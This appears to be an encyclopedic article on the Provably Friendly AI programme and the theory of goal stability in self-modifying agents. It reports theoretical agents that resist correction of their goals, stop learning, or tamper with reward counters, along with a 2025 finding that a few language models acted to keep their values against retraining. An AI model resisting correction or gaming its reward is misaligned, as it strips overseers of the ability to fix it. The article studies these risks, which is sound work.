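# Provably Friendly AI and the search for mathematical proofs of goal stability

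## What was to be proved, and why proof seemed necessary

Provably Friendly AI is the usual name for a research aim of the 2000s and early 2010s, which was to design an artificial intelligence that could repeatedly rewrite its own program, grow far more capable than its makers, and come with a mathematical proof that it would keep its original benevolent goals. Its main proponents were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, and the small nonprofit where he worked, the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nobody built such a system, and MIRI later changed course, but the effort produced arguments and theorems about how far a reasoning agent can justify trusting its own future versions.

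"Friendly", when capitalized, is a technical term. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it for AI systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, from the point when the systems can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however advanced they later become.

### Goals, rewrites and proofs

The theory mostly treats an AI as an agent with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. For each possible action, the agent averages those numbers, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is, and then takes the action with the highest average. Suppose one plan has a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10, another has a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 20, and failure is worth 0. The averages are 9 and 10, so the agent takes the second plan. The agent's beliefs affect only the probabilities, not the utility function, so an agent with accurate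 beliefs can still have a goal like maximizing the number of smiling faces.

In *self-modification*, an agent changes its own program or builds a replacement for itself. The program that runs afterwards is its *successor*. An AI that is good at programming has a reason to modify itself, since a better program would serve its goals better. *Goal stability* means that the agent's goals stay the same through any number of these changes.

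Harrison's *Formal Proof* defines a *formal proof* as one written in a precise artificial language that admits only a fixed repertoire of steps. For example, one step derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A simple program can check such a proof line by line without using the meaning of the statements. The check establishes only that the steps follow the rules. Whether the last line is true depends on the rules themselves and on the axioms, the statements assumed without proof. A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A *consistent* system never proves both a statement and its negation, but this is a weaker property because such a system can still prove false statements.

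### From design features to an invariant

Most of the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* concerns design. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work for a while and would then fail completely as the system improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control such a system by force. Safety therefore had to depend entirely on the AI's own goals. He even sketched a "truly perfect" Friendly AI, which would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. The features he proposed for working toward that ideal, including layered mistake detection, ethical injunctions and a hardware "flight recorder", are engineering precautions.

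Three years later the vocabulary had become mathematical. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) split the problem into three tasks: keeping a "well-specified abstract invariant" (a property that holds before and after every change) in a goal system that modifies itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for the invariant that would not automatically wipe out the human species. Yudkowsky called the last task the hard part. An AI whose invariant is a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger numbers representing reward, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

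He described the first task, preserving the invariant, as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He was too optimistic. A result in logic called Löb's theorem turned out to be an obstacle, and most of the programme's later mathematics went into this task. His other warning has held up better. A guarantee of goal stability protects a bad goal as well as a good one, and among the ways to exterminate humanity he listed an AI that improves itself by strict deduction and preserves its invariant perfectly, built by people who did not understand what that invariant would do.

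The 2004 paper proposed that the AI should preserve the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. Yudkowsky illustrated *volition* with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not get him the diamond. His volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everybody at once: "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together, and so on. The AI would act on it only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Where those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI was to leave the matter pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

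This makes the invariant a procedure for working out what to value, not a list of values. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues explained the appeal in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). An AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, so fixed values are undesirable, but most random changes to values would be worse. In theory, a fixed procedure that allows for moral learning avoids both problems.

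Collective volition is a difficult target for a proof. Yudkowsky defined it in what he called poetic terms, and one clause of the definition allows the procedure to rewrite or entirely replace itself. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited the new theory with removing an old ambiguity, the institute's earlier reliance on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but complained that it left several of his earlier criticisms unanswered. The mathematical work mostly represented the goal to be preserved as an unspecified symbol in a formula.

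### The argument from accumulating error

Why insist on proof at all, when engineers trust their lives to aircraft that nobody has proved safe? The answer turns on the number of rewrites. Suppose each one carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals. The chance that a million rewrites leave them intact is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

so the goals go wrong with a probability of about 63 percent. After three million rewrites the figure is 95 percent. After a billion, the chance of survival is a decimal point followed by more than four hundred zeros.

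Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI might need to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic one, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, asked for techniques that would survive a billion. To keep the total risk over a billion rewrites to 1 percent, each rewrite can have only about a one in a hundred billion chance of failing. Testing can't realistically establish a rate that low, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take some 300 billion rewrites without a failure.

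In September 2005, formal proof came up on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed such plans. A correspondent pointed out that no program can verify every other program. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, replied in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs* (Goertzel, 2005) that formally checking software looked like a prerequisite for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities like a human's), because an ordinary bug could stop a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a MIRI post of October 2013, quotes Yudkowsky's own comment from September 2005. He conceded that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but noted that engineers do get machine-checked proofs of processors, because humans choose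 the intermediate results and the machine fills in and checks the rest. He added that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure."

If each judgement in a chain is 99 percent reliable, and the judgements fail independently, a chain of ten holds about 90 percent of the time and a chain of ten thousand practically never. In a formal proof, by contrast, each step preserves truth, so adding steps doesn't make the conclusion less reliable. This requires the proof system to be sound and not just consistent, since a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. The same reasoning applies to an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. If it proves each change safe from the same axioms, and the axioms are good, then all the proofs are good together.

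Yudkowsky (2008) put the analogy with chips at the centre of a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which had circulated as a draft of August 2006. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its maker cannot patch it afterwards. Humans are too careless to check a proof of billions of steps, and the theorem provers of the day were too weak to find one alone, so engineers combined human and machine work. He suggested that a true AI might have both abilities in one mind, inventing large changes to its own code and verifying them with extreme reliability.

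The 63 percent figure depends on two assumptions, either of which could be wrong. One is that every rewrite carries the same risk of error, when the risk may shrink as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If the first rewrite has a one in a hundred chance of error, and each later rewrite has a tenth of the risk of the one before, the total risk is only about 1.1 percent, however many rewrites there are. But somebody would have to know in advance that the risk will fall this way, and the first rewrites, made when the AI is least competent, determine what comes later.

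The errors may also not be independent. Probability theory can handle this case with a submartingale, a quantity that on average never falls from one step to the next. If X is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the health of the AI's goals, with 0 meaning corruption beyond repair, the assumption is that each rewrite leaves X on average at least as high as it was. Since X cannot exceed 1, its average cannot exceed the probability that it is above 0. An AI that starts at X = 0.99 therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of never reaching 0, through any number of rewrites, and it does not have to produce a formal proof. But without a way to measure X in a real machine, or to establish the condition on its average, this result mostly restates what one would like to have. The argument from accumulating error does establish that long-run safety needs a guarantee whose failures do not accumulate.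 The further claim that only a proof could supply one rested on the lack of a worked-out alternative.

Yudkowsky had another reason for urgency. He thought that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly and let its values drift. Once it became clever enough to make guaranteed changes to itself, whatever values it had at that point would freeze permanently. On this view, the AI's goals would eventually become stable anyway, and its designers could influence only which goals it preserved.

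### The property itself

The clearest account of what would be proved came in March 2010, in an exchange on Goertzel's blog. *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, 2010) first summarised provably Friendly AI in a way that Yudkowsky, then Goertzel's colleague at the Singularity Institute, called "a bit of a strawman". Goertzel revised the post to include Yudkowsky's correction. Yudkowsky wrote that the proof would concern the AI's own cognitive processes, which run in the highly deterministic environment of a processor, rather than a good outcome in the physical universe. One would try to prove that the AI, given its beliefs, will try to maximise a particular goal function, and that it will provably preserve this entire property "(including this clause)" as it modifies itself.

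The words in brackets do a lot of work. Call the goal function G, and say that a program A has the property P if two things are true of it:

1. A chooses the actions that, by its own beliefs, it expects to score highest on G.
2. A replaces itself only with programs that also have P.

Without the second condition, the guarantee would last only one generation. A would build a successor that pursues G, but that successor might build something that pursues any other goal. With the second condition, every program in the sequence has P by induction, because the first program has it and any program that has it builds a successor that has it too. P appears in its own definition, but logicians have standard ways to construct such self-referring statements. The main difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, because A has to prove that its successor has P, and the successor will itself rely on proofs.

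Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the first condition with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Garry Kasparov at chess. Someone inspecting Deep Blue might well establish that it searches for winning positions and avoids losing ones, but not that it would beat Kasparov. They also distinguished failed tactics from botched changes to an agent's own goals. An agent whose tactic fails can update its picture of the world and try again, so nobody needs a proof about tactics. An agent that botches a change to its goals no longer has the old goals that might have led it to correct the mistake. They expected most agents to want stable goals anyway, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. The proof was meant to ensure that an agent that wants to keep its goals succeeds in doing so.

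Fifteen months before the exchange, *What I Think, If Not Why* had already applied the guarantee to the AI's "internal search criterion for actions, rather than external consequences", so Yudkowsky did not invent this narrow reading in response to the criticism.

### Internally and physically Friendly

Goertzel accepted the correction and introduced terms for the distinction. An *internally Friendly* AI provably pursues the right goal and keeps it, while a *physically Friendly* AI has good effects on the world. He was interested in the first mainly as a step toward the second, and he doubted that anyone could complete the remaining steps.

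Goertzel's extreme example has aliens who annihilate any planet that gives rise to a being with an IQ over 1000. An AI that reached that level would bring about the end of the world even if it were internally Friendly. Goertzel thought a proof could reasonably assume that there are no such aliens, as long as the assumption was explicit. His deeper point was that any proof about effects in the world has to start from physical laws, which people have inferred from a finite number of observations. A physicist of the 1800s could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible from the laws of the day. Goertzel wrote that a proof of physical Friendliness would, at the very best, be as good as that one.

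He considered one case in which the gap nearly closes. If human minds ran as software on the same computer as the AI, most of what could happen to them would happen in that deterministic setting, where a proof about computation would also apply, although someone outside could still attack the computer.

The gap matters because the proved property depends so heavily on the phrase "given its beliefs". An AI with property P and false beliefs about biology could poison everyone while trying to cure them, and the theorem would still be true of it. Yudkowsky held that a capable agent can notice and correct a mistaken belief. That is persuasive when there is time to correct the mistake, but in Goertzel's alien scenario there would be none.

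Three days later, Goertzel took up only the stability half of the problem in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), where he called a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period, whatever those goals are. He guessed that steadfastness would be fairly easy to prove for an AI that is not allowed to rewrite all of itself. In his design, a fixed outside component, the Goal Evaluator, scores possible futures, and a fixed supervising program searches for better operating programs and installs the one with the best predicted score. The goal includes keeping this arrangement in place. (The title comes from a friend's remark that such an AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals.) If the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware, the system should keep its goal. Goertzel had worked out part of a proof but did not publish one.

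Goertzel thought the really hard problem was the evaluator, which must adjust the details of a goal as the world changes while keeping the goal's spirit, which is subjective. Yudkowsky had similarly held in 2004 that choosing the invariant was far harder than preserving it. They disagreed about how much of the AI could be permanent. Goertzel fixed the AI's central parts to make the problem tractable, intending to relax the restriction later, while Yudkowsky wanted a property that would survive the replacement of any part.

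### Why MIRI avoided the word "provably"

By 2013 MIRI's staff were trying to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people kept taking it as a promise of certainty. MIRI explained the problem using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor large numbers. Cryptographers called such systems "provably secure", but their security depends on the assumption that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, a possibility that the formal definition of security had left out. Other attackers read secrets from a computer's power consumption or radiation, which security proofs usually ignore. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva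 and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof in 2007, and two years later Hwang and colleagues easily broke the scheme because of an error in the proof that nobody had spotted.

Two doubts therefore remain about any proved system. The specification, meaning the mathematical statement of what the system must do, may fail to capture what people care about, and the proof may contain a mistake. MIRI expected the first problem to be worse for Friendliness than for security, because specifying Friendliness takes a good deal of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critical post on the institute's strategy, emphasized the second doubt. It also predicted that any AGI people actually built would stray far from its mathematical origins, so a theorem about the ideal design might not apply to the machine.

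The argument from accumulating error still holds despite these doubts, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the axioms, the specification or the checking program is faulty. That risk arises only once, at the start, so if nothing else can go wrong, it is still 10 percent after a billion rewrites. Without the proof, the independent errors described above would bring the risk to almost 100 percent over the same number of rewrites. A proof would therefore stop the risk from growing with each rewrite, but a 10 percent risk is still alarming when everyone's life is at stake.

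MIRI put the case more boldly, saying that a Friendly AI might work if they proved it correct, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." That last claim goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody had shown that every other way of keeping errors from piling up must fail. In a footnote, MIRI softened it a little, saying that it did not expect to have to verify an entire AGI and imagined that proofs might cover only a top layer of control.

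In the post, MIRI also tried to settle what Yudkowsky had promised. The original version said that critics often accused him of advocating "provably friendly" AGI, but that MIRI had found no example of his using the phrase. A reader then sent in several passages with similar wording, which MIRI added in October 2014. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and in a comment that month he had written of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". In December 2008 he wrote that the only way he could see to hit such a narrow target was with a mind that modifies itself with deterministic precision, through changes "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". The fourth passage was the 2005 mailing-list comment. Someone who read the 2008 phrases on their own could reasonably expect a proof that the AI would be safe.

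## The murder-pill argument that a rational agent keeps its goals

It would be hard to prove that an AI keeps its goals if the AI wanted to change them. Friendly AI theorists thought that almost any agent would want to keep its goals, and they argued for this with the story of Gandhi and a pill that would make him want to kill.

Yudkowsky used a version of the murder-pill argument in his *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter to answer the common objection that a powerful AI can edit its own source code and so will break any constraint its makers put there. He replied that an AI that can rewrite its goals still needs a reason to do so. In the 2006 draft, he used himself as the example, saying he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, "because currently I prefer that my fellow humans not die." By 2010, the example used Gandhi instead.

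The argument doesn't depend on the agent being good. *Preference stability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, applies it to an AI that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. If that AI stopped caring about paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so by default it avoids any change to itself that would make it stop caring.

### The argument step by step

The story has five premises:

1. The agent has a utility function and takes the action with the highest expected utility.
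2. Changing its own goals is one of its possible actions, and it judges that action by the consequences, like any other.
3. It correctly predicts that after the change it would act on the new goals.
4. It scores the predicted future with the utility function it has now.
5. An agent with different goals would usually achieve less of what the present utility function rewards.

It follows that the agent will usually refuse to change its goals, but it could still change them by mistake. Gandhi, for example, would take the murder pill if he thought it was an aspirin, however much he hates killing. Yudkowsky raised this problem immediately, asking, "But what if I try to modify myself, and make a mistake?" His answer was formal proof. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise expected most utility functions to be stable only if the AI can correctly predict the result of modifying itself.

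A numerical example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. In this example, Gandhi expects to save 100 people if he refuses the pill and nobody if he takes it. His present utility function counts lives saved, while the one he would have after taking the pill counts how many of those 100 people die.

| Utility function | Refuse the pill | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Present (lives saved) | 100 | 0 |
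| Future (lives lost) | 0 | 100 |
| Present, with a bribe that saves 150 other people | 100 | 150 |

He should refuse the pill according to his present values, although he should accept it according to the values he would have after taking it. He refuses because he decides before taking the pill, using his present values.

The last row adds a bribe, an offer to pay for medicine that will save 150 other people if Gandhi takes the pill. Under his present utility function, taking the pill now scores 150 and refusing scores 100. He would have to check that his murderous future self could not undo the benefit. If he expected to kill 60 of the 150 afterwards, the total would fall to 90 and he should refuse again. So a rational agent accepts a change of goals when the change serves its present goals better than refusing would.

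### Omohundro's drive to preserve goals

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this thought to AI in general. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, he argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it.

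His case also supports the first premise, that the agent has a utility function. Many programs have only a mix of implicit goals. In a talk on the paper in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better. A system that examines its own design will want to remove such inconsistencies, and according to a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. The system will also want to make that function explicit, because its future versions will modify themselves too, and they can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. Otherwise a mutation or a malicious suggestion might lead a book-loving agent to burn books.

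Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-modification. A system with no access to its own code might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or write a new layer of software on top of itself and improve that. If he was right, people have to rely on the system's goals for safety.

He also listed three exceptions, in which an agent would willingly change its utility function:

- The utility function may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, the way to score well is to overwrite the stored function.
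- The function may take up a lot of memory, in which case the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- An agent in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and showing it to its opponents. They would then have reason to leave it alone. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

Omohundro considered the first two unlikely in practice. The third works like Gandhi's bribe. The agent accepts a somewhat different goal because deterrence serves its current one. This could matter if powerful AI systems ever had to bargain or fight with each other.

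### Selling pacifism one percent at a time

A large bribe forces Gandhi to weigh everything at once. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, imagines offering him small ones instead. Each pill makes Gandhi 1 percent less reluctant to murder and comes with a million dollars. Gandhi accepts the first because he would still be 99 percent as pacifist as before and very unlikely to hurt anyone. He could also give the money to charity and perhaps save lives.

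Suppose Gandhi decides that his pacifism can safely fall to 95 percent and no further. After five pills, he cares a little less about pacifism and finds 90 percent acceptable. At 90 percent, he is happy with 85. If he is always willing to lose five more points, he will end up killing everyone he sees, which the original Gandhi would never have agreed to for any amount of money.

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to commit to a limit in advance. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth pill. He would then collect five million dollars and stop. Without a commitment like this, a Gandhi who foresees where the pills lead should refuse even the first, although that pill alone is nearly harmless.

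Gandhi's mistake was to predict how his successor would treat other people but not which pills that successor would take. The property that Yudkowsky wanted to prove rules out this mistake with a self-referring clause. A rule that only required each successor to be close to its predecessor would let small changes add up.

### Three ways to value one's own future

The murder-pill argument assumes that an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but it's possible to build agents that don't. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically which kinds of agent keep their goals.

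At each time step in the model, the agent takes an ordinary action in the world and also chooses the program, or the utility function, that it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real machine could do. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so the utility k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. The agent's total discounted utility can be at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

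Everitt and colleagues illustrated the three kinds of agent with an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it gets for legal moves and wins. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command because every later moment then scores 1, the maximum, whether it wins or loses. Everitt and colleagues proved that this policy is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation. At worst, the agent's only goal becomes surviving to keep receiving its meaningless score, and it could be hard to stop.

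An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its present utility function but wrongly assumes that its present program will keep choosing its actions after any modification. It therefore predicts that typing the command will have no effect on how well it plays. This makes it indifferent to typing the command, and it may wreck its own goals or circuits by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that the modified program will be the one choosing. It sees that a future self with a guaranteed score of 1 would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games, so it doesn't type the command. Gandhi reasons the same way about the murder pill.

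The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every program it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the current program chooses optimally but is about to adopt a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting that successor has a lower expected utility than keeping the current program. An optimal program would therefore not adopt it. The same reasoning applies to each later program.

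The theorem has several conditions:

- The initial program must be exactly optimal, with no margin of error.
- The agent must know in advance what each modification would do to it.
- The utility function must neither reward nor punish modifications as such, and a modification must not by itself affect what the agent observes.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. A successor may contain terrible instructions for circumstances that will never arise.

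Bill Hibbard, the early critic of Yudkowsky's work, proved in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. But other policies that the agent considers equally good could still modify it in bad ways, and Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies. It still allows a realistic agent to replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

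Everitt and colleagues admitted that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since by definition they maximize exactly what the designers measure. I think the paper's value lies more in its two negative theorems, which are less obvious.

 They identify two natural ways of building an agent, both of them easy to choose by accident, in which the murder-pill argument fails.

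### The same drive resists correction

Everitt and colleagues pointed out that if the designers specify the initial utility function badly and later want to fix it, a realistic agent will resist. If they plan for the function to change as the agent learns more about human values, the agent may also rewrite itself to stop learning, because each update, like a small dose of the murder pill, would lead it to choose actions that score lower on its present function.

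Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described the same difficulty. Designers cannot start with an agent that has no motivation, because it would do nothing, not even learn. But most initial values would lead the agent to prevent any further update to them, and an agent that learns while it works has many opportunities to influence what it learns. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to make the fixed goal a procedure for moral learning would avoid this difficulty, but only if the designers got the procedure right the first time.

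A stable utility function doesn't stop the agent from cheating, either. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess AI tampering with the program that reports its wins. Omohundro's talk has a similar example, a robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter. The robot can keep that goal and raise the number directly, without playing another game.

Whether trained systems behave like realistic agents is an empirical question. In 2025, researchers told language models that retraining would change their values. A few models acted to keep their current values, but most did not.

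### Small errors of choice can grow

The theorem assumes perfect choices, which no real machine makes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that whether an almost perfect agent would almost keep its goals depends on the kind of imperfection.

They started with an agent that doesn't always choose the best action. Its first choice, which includes the choice of a successor, may cost it up to a small amount ε of expected utility. Suppose the successors it sets in motion will be losing an amount δ by step t. Because of discounting, the initial agent counts that loss as only γ^(t−1) × δ, and the loss is within its margin of error as long as this figure is no more than ε. So the loss at step t can be as large as

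ε / γ^(t−1).

The possible loss grows exponentially until it equals everything the agent could have gained. If γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100. With ε at 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 500, and it reaches 100 after roughly 920 steps. Heavier discounting makes it grow faster. If γ is 0.9 and the initial error is the same fraction of the maximum, the guarantee no longer limits the loss after about 90 steps.

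The other imperfections don't build up like this. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too strong a preference for the near future. Such an agent rejects any modification that it judges to be worse, so it stays about as wrong as it was at the start. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, and γ is again 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of 100, whether at the first step or the millionth.

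The loss can be large even if it is constant. If the agent's beliefs about its next observation are off by up to one percentage point, the formula allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that. An agent that can lose that much is hardly safe, even though self-modification doesn't make the loss worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues did not claim that every imperfect agent will decay. They assumed that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human can correct it. The exponential growth comes from the discounting, which gives a disaster a thousand steps away so little weight that an error that counts as tiny today can include it. As γ approaches 1, the possible loss stays close to ε for much longer. Someone who discounted the future as the agent does would lose no more than ε. But designers may build in discounting only to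 make the computation manageable, and still care a great deal about what happens later.

The result supports the proof-based programme on one point, that wanting to keep one's goals is not enough. An agent with the right goals can still lose them through slightly careless choices. Unlike the argument from accumulating error, the result does not depend on a series of separate accidents, because a single small lapse in choosing the first successor may be enough.

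### When the meaning of a goal shifts

Gandhi knows what killing is, and he'll still know after he takes the pill, but an AI that learns may lose the concepts that define its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its *ontology*, the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If the agent's goal refers to things that the new model lacks, the goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

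His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent's utility function hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer use it to score anything.

De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal and tried it on a toy problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for a translation between the two models that let each predict the other's moves and observations as well as possible.

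In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one. Its second square matched the old second, and its fourth matched the old third. The middle square, which had no counterpart, was split about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as common sense would suggest.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considered avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its own perceptions, which stay the same when its theory of the world changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate.

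The murder-pill argument does not help an agent choose among translations of its utility function. Under the argument, the agent judges a proposed change by its present utility function, but several translations may agree with that function wherever it applies and differ only in the new cases it does not cover. An agent could copy the formula for its goal without error through a billion rewrites and still end up pursuing something its makers would not recognize.

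The essay *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) raises this worry on a much larger scale. Vincent Conitzer, an academic AI researcher and game theorist, considers what might happen now that companies are trying to build AI that designs better AI. He asks whether people could still understand what an agent was doing, though he doesn't dispute that it would want to keep its goals. In his most extreme scenario, the AI thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way from humans. Even if it wanted to consult them about its decisions, their answers might be of little use, much as a dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk but can't help its owner choose between moving to Japan and Turkey. People then couldn't decide what their old goals should mean in the AI's new terms.

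Many people at AI companies hope to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Conitzer is sceptical of this too, and calls full automation a contradiction in terms. Once people start such a process and stop contributing to it, the system they started with is either aligned or it isn't, and building that system was the last alignment work they did. He allows one possible exception, an AI that faithfully simulates human beings and consults them along the way, but nobody can do this at present. A less faithful simulation would depend on the AI's own learned model of people, which would be part of the system that people had already tried to align.

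## The Gödel machine, and its successors that test instead of prove

The murder-pill argument applies only to agents that correctly predict what a change to themselves will do. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that would make those predictions by proof. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems rely on formulas that refer to themselves. He set out to design an optimally efficient problem solver rather than a safe one, but his design comes close to the kind of agent Yudkowsky had in mind.

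### How the machine works

The Gödel machine is a computer with a single lifetime, divided into time steps. Its software starts with two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, including itself.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which describe four things besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability:

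- The hardware. One axiom might state that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- The environment, as far as the designers know it. They may know only that one of many probability distributions is the right one.
- The machine's own initial program, in full. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
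- The utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect in the rest of its life. It takes into account the cost of computing, including the cost of searching for proofs.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only in permitted ways, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the current contents of the machine's memory, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step. Each program gets running time in proportion to a probability the designers assign it in advance, and the total time available doubles every round. If there are only two possible instructions, a program of ten instructions might have a probability of 1 in 1,024. It would run for one step in the tenth round and 1,024 steps in the twentieth.

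Such a program also writes a candidate rewrite. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is the machine's current utility function, and t is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the machine has proved this theorem, it hands control to the new code, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even u.

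"Do not switch" means continuing the search, which may lead to a better rewrite later. Suppose a candidate would bring in 60 units of reward, but the search is expected to find another worth 80, even after the delay. The target theorem is then false for the first candidate, although that candidate may be far better than the present program.

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, whenever the Gödel machine rewrites itself, making the switch has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem applies to any utility function that can be written formally, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already contains this comparison.

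"Optimal" has a narrow meaning here. A machine with a slow searcher may correctly accept a mediocre rewrite because waiting for a better one would lose too much utility, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough, because they have to be true of the real hardware and environment. If they are wrong about the environment, the machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement and then carry it out.

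### A rewrite it can justify and one it cannot

One of Schmidhuber's examples gives the Gödel machine a time-limited version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, as its initial problem solver. This solver needs an enormous set-up phase before it does anything useful, but in the example's environment the machine can get the highest possible reward just by pressing a lever repeatedly. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. If switching now leaves time for 1,000 presses, a machine that doesn't switch now can manage at most 999, whatever it proves later.

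Schmidhuber thought it might be just as easy to justify making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, since the change would take a negligible fraction of the machine's life. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, two researchers at MIRI, gave a reason to doubt this in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). The faster program would be another Gödel machine with the same axioms, and it would act on whatever it proved. The present machine would therefore have to show that those proofs are trustworthy, which no consistent system can show about itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

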